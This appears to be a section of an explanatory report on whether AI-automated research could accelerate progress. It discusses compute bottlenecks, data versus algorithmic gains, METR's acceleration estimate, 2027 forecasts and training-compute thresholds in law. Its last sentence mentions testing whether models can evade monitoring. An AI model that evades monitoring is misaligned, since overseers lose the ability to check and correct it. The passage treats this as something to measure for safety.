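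Here *R* is the speed of research, *L* is labour by people or AI, *C* is compute for experiments, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. Suppose labour increases 100-fold while compute stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, the two are good substitutes, and research becomes 30 times as fast. As ρ approaches 0, the speedup approaches 10. With ρ = −1, the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. Research then becomes only 1.98 times as fast, and no increase in labour alone could more than double its speed.

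In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. Their result depends on how they measure compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the measure is total research compute, but complements if it is the number of experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Four companies are too few to show which measure is right.

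The argument for large experiments is that some designs behave differently at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but not in large ones. However, better researchers waste fewer experiments. In Sherburn's test, the best model matched the best human expert with 2.3 times less compute. That saving alone would not free up enough compute to keep a million AI researchers busy.

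*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) uses an intermediate formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is labour and *C* is compute. With compute fixed, doubling the amount of AI labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. In the feedback model, this raises the threshold for acceleration from *r* = 1 to *r* = 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so progress in the *r* = 1.5 case would slow down instead of accelerating.

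More efficient learners might lower the threshold again by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment only has to reach a certain level of performance, a learner that needs half the compute allows twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. But if an experiment has to use a fixed share of a frontier run's compute, the number of experiments doesn't change.

### Savings that need growing compute

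If past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs, they are a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Using work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have improved only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of this slower progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

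Davidson agrees that this makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with algorithms from only a few months or a year earlier. In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and another a year later with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it had still used 10²⁵ operations for the second model, the new algorithms would have matched the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times.

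On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about three quarters of the first. That would lower an *r* of 1.5 to 1.1, which still gives acceleration, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, which does not. Many estimates of *r* are close to 1, so a modest correction can determine whether progress accelerates. Companies could settle the question by training models with their newest algorithms at last year's scale and publishing the results, as Davidson asks them to.

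Scale-dependence can also support the case for an explosion. Forethought suggests that each level of compute unlocks its own pool of improvements. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10³² operations might yield many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. Larger runs also make such improvements easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but in a small test it might lose to a well-tuned one. The history of small gains at fixed compute would then be weak evidence about progress in a later period.

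### Better algorithms or better data

The argument also depends on what produced past gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

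Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the learner itself, apart from the Transformer, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, methods for processing longer texts, and engineering that makes programs run more efficiently on their chips. The gains from such engineering are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Companies may also count these gains twice. If a company buys more chips, loses some of their speed to slow connections and then recovers it, the company may count the recovered speed as an algorithmic gain even though it has already counted the new chips as added compute.

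Byrnes illustrates this with Nanochat, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training Nanochat costs $73. The 600-fold saving plausibly breaks down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better text. These are rough guesses, but they fit Patel and Han's comparison, in which better data also saved more compute than better recipes did.

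Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. Patel thinks companies have mainly trained them on more and better data, including the models' own solutions from reinforcement learning. Patel's evidence is an estimate that open models trail closed ones by only four months, since competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks this way. The argument is suggestive at best, because open-model developers read the same papers as everyone else and can invent their own tricks.

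Kaplan and Patel disagree less than it seems, because Kaplan contrasts algorithms with compute, while Patel contrasts learning efficiency with data. A company that trains on better text gets more capability from the same compute, which looks like algorithmic progress when models are compared by training compute. Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would separate the gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms.

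If most past gains came from better data, improving architectures addresses the smaller source of progress. A 2.6-fold saving from the learner alone would then be a bigger achievement than the conversion to months suggests, since it equals 3.6 years of learner improvements at 30% a year. Progress could still accelerate, because agents can also write training text and build practice tasks. Epoch AI considers it possible for better practice environments alone to drive an explosion.

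Byrnes, unusually, takes the small gains to suggest that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with a given approach. Progress could therefore be sudden if somebody discovers a different approach that needs far less data and compute, although the efficiency of today's language models has improved only gradually.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI caused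 about 80% of the current acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the speedup. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models show a similar change a year later, possibly just because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

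The timing fits this explanation well. Epoch AI also found that the best models of any company began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. If AI researchers were now adding a second speedup of the same size, the frontier should be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but according to nostalgebraist, it is not.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but questions how much of it AI caused. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once the calculation includes that compute, AI's share falls below half. This matters for the feedback loop because AI labour can multiply within weeks, while more chips require factories, power and money.

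OpenAI's pretraining loss is a more direct measure of learning, since it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and a colleague (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed collection of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

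A lower loss can come from a more efficient learner, more compute or more suitable data, and the published curve does not separate these. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved this problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused compute within a few months. The loss would then drop sharply without any research help from AI systems, but it would not keep falling at the same speed.

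### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives METR's report a lot of weight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to calculate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. All of them expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In their previous forecast, even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

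They reach similar dates by several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. But the most aggressive version of that model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They acknowledge that the model was wrong and have not worked out why, so its date deserves less weight than the extrapolations.

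According to the Epoch AI article, automating AI research is unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically, because compute will probably be a strong bottleneck. The article still gives about a 15% chance of very rapid progress, on the order of 100,000-fold in a year.

The AI Futures Project mainly predicts when AI will be able to take over research, while the Epoch AI article estimates how fast progress would be after that. Even if AI replaces the best researchers in 2027, a shortage of compute could still slow later progress. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the assumption that AI caused most of Anthropic's speedup. If the late arrival of reinforcement learning caused it instead, the project loses its main reason for updating its forecast.

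### Fields with little data

More sample-efficient learners would help most in fields where data are scarce. Patel argues that poor sample efficiency is tolerable for common office work, because a company can teach a model a skill once, using enormous amounts of data and compute, and then apply that skill in billions of conversations.

Robotics has no comparable supply of examples. A person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, but according to Patel, even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. Suppose a task takes a million hours of demonstrations at $30 an hour. A data multiplier of 10 would lower the cost from $30 million to $3 million, and 100 operators could record the demonstrations in about a year instead of ten. Using ten times the compute per demonstration could easily be worthwhile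 for this saving.

Searches run by language-model agents have so far mostly optimised learners for text, so they do not show that robots would benefit. A bias that links neighbouring words, like Primer's short convolution, has no obvious use for judging how hard to grip a cup. To find better learners for robots, a search would have to score them on robot data, and each test takes longer and wears out equipment.

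### Rules that depend on training compute

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. More efficient learners let developers build capable models below that number. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss powerful models. Anthropic called this threshold a starting point when it supported California's law SB 53. The threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

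Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. A tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 25 months if it improves threefold, after which lawmakers would have to lower it again. Lower thresholds also cover more ordinary models, so repeated reductions would eventually burden many small developers.

International agreements that monitor large computing clusters face a similar problem. The forum user backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that dangerous models may soon need so little compute that developers could train them on unmonitored chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods need a third as many. Matching that model would then still take 10²⁶ operations, which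 is hard to hide.

If many efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, limits on the size of runs would stay effective for longer, because efficiency under the limit would improve more slowly. One proposed treaty that Forethought discusses caps runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restricts AI research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Slower improvement under the cap would weaken the case for restricting research. Forethought expects plans that let runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms to stay effective for less time, because larger runs would make better algorithms more valuable and easier to find.

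A learner that needs less data but more compute, like the ensembles in the Slowrun, moves a model towards the threshold, while one with a high compute multiplier moves it away. Kaplan's proposal would use several measures rather than a single number. According to Radar Digital, it would test a finished model's capabilities and whether the model can evade monitoring, and measure how much of the work on new systems AI already does.
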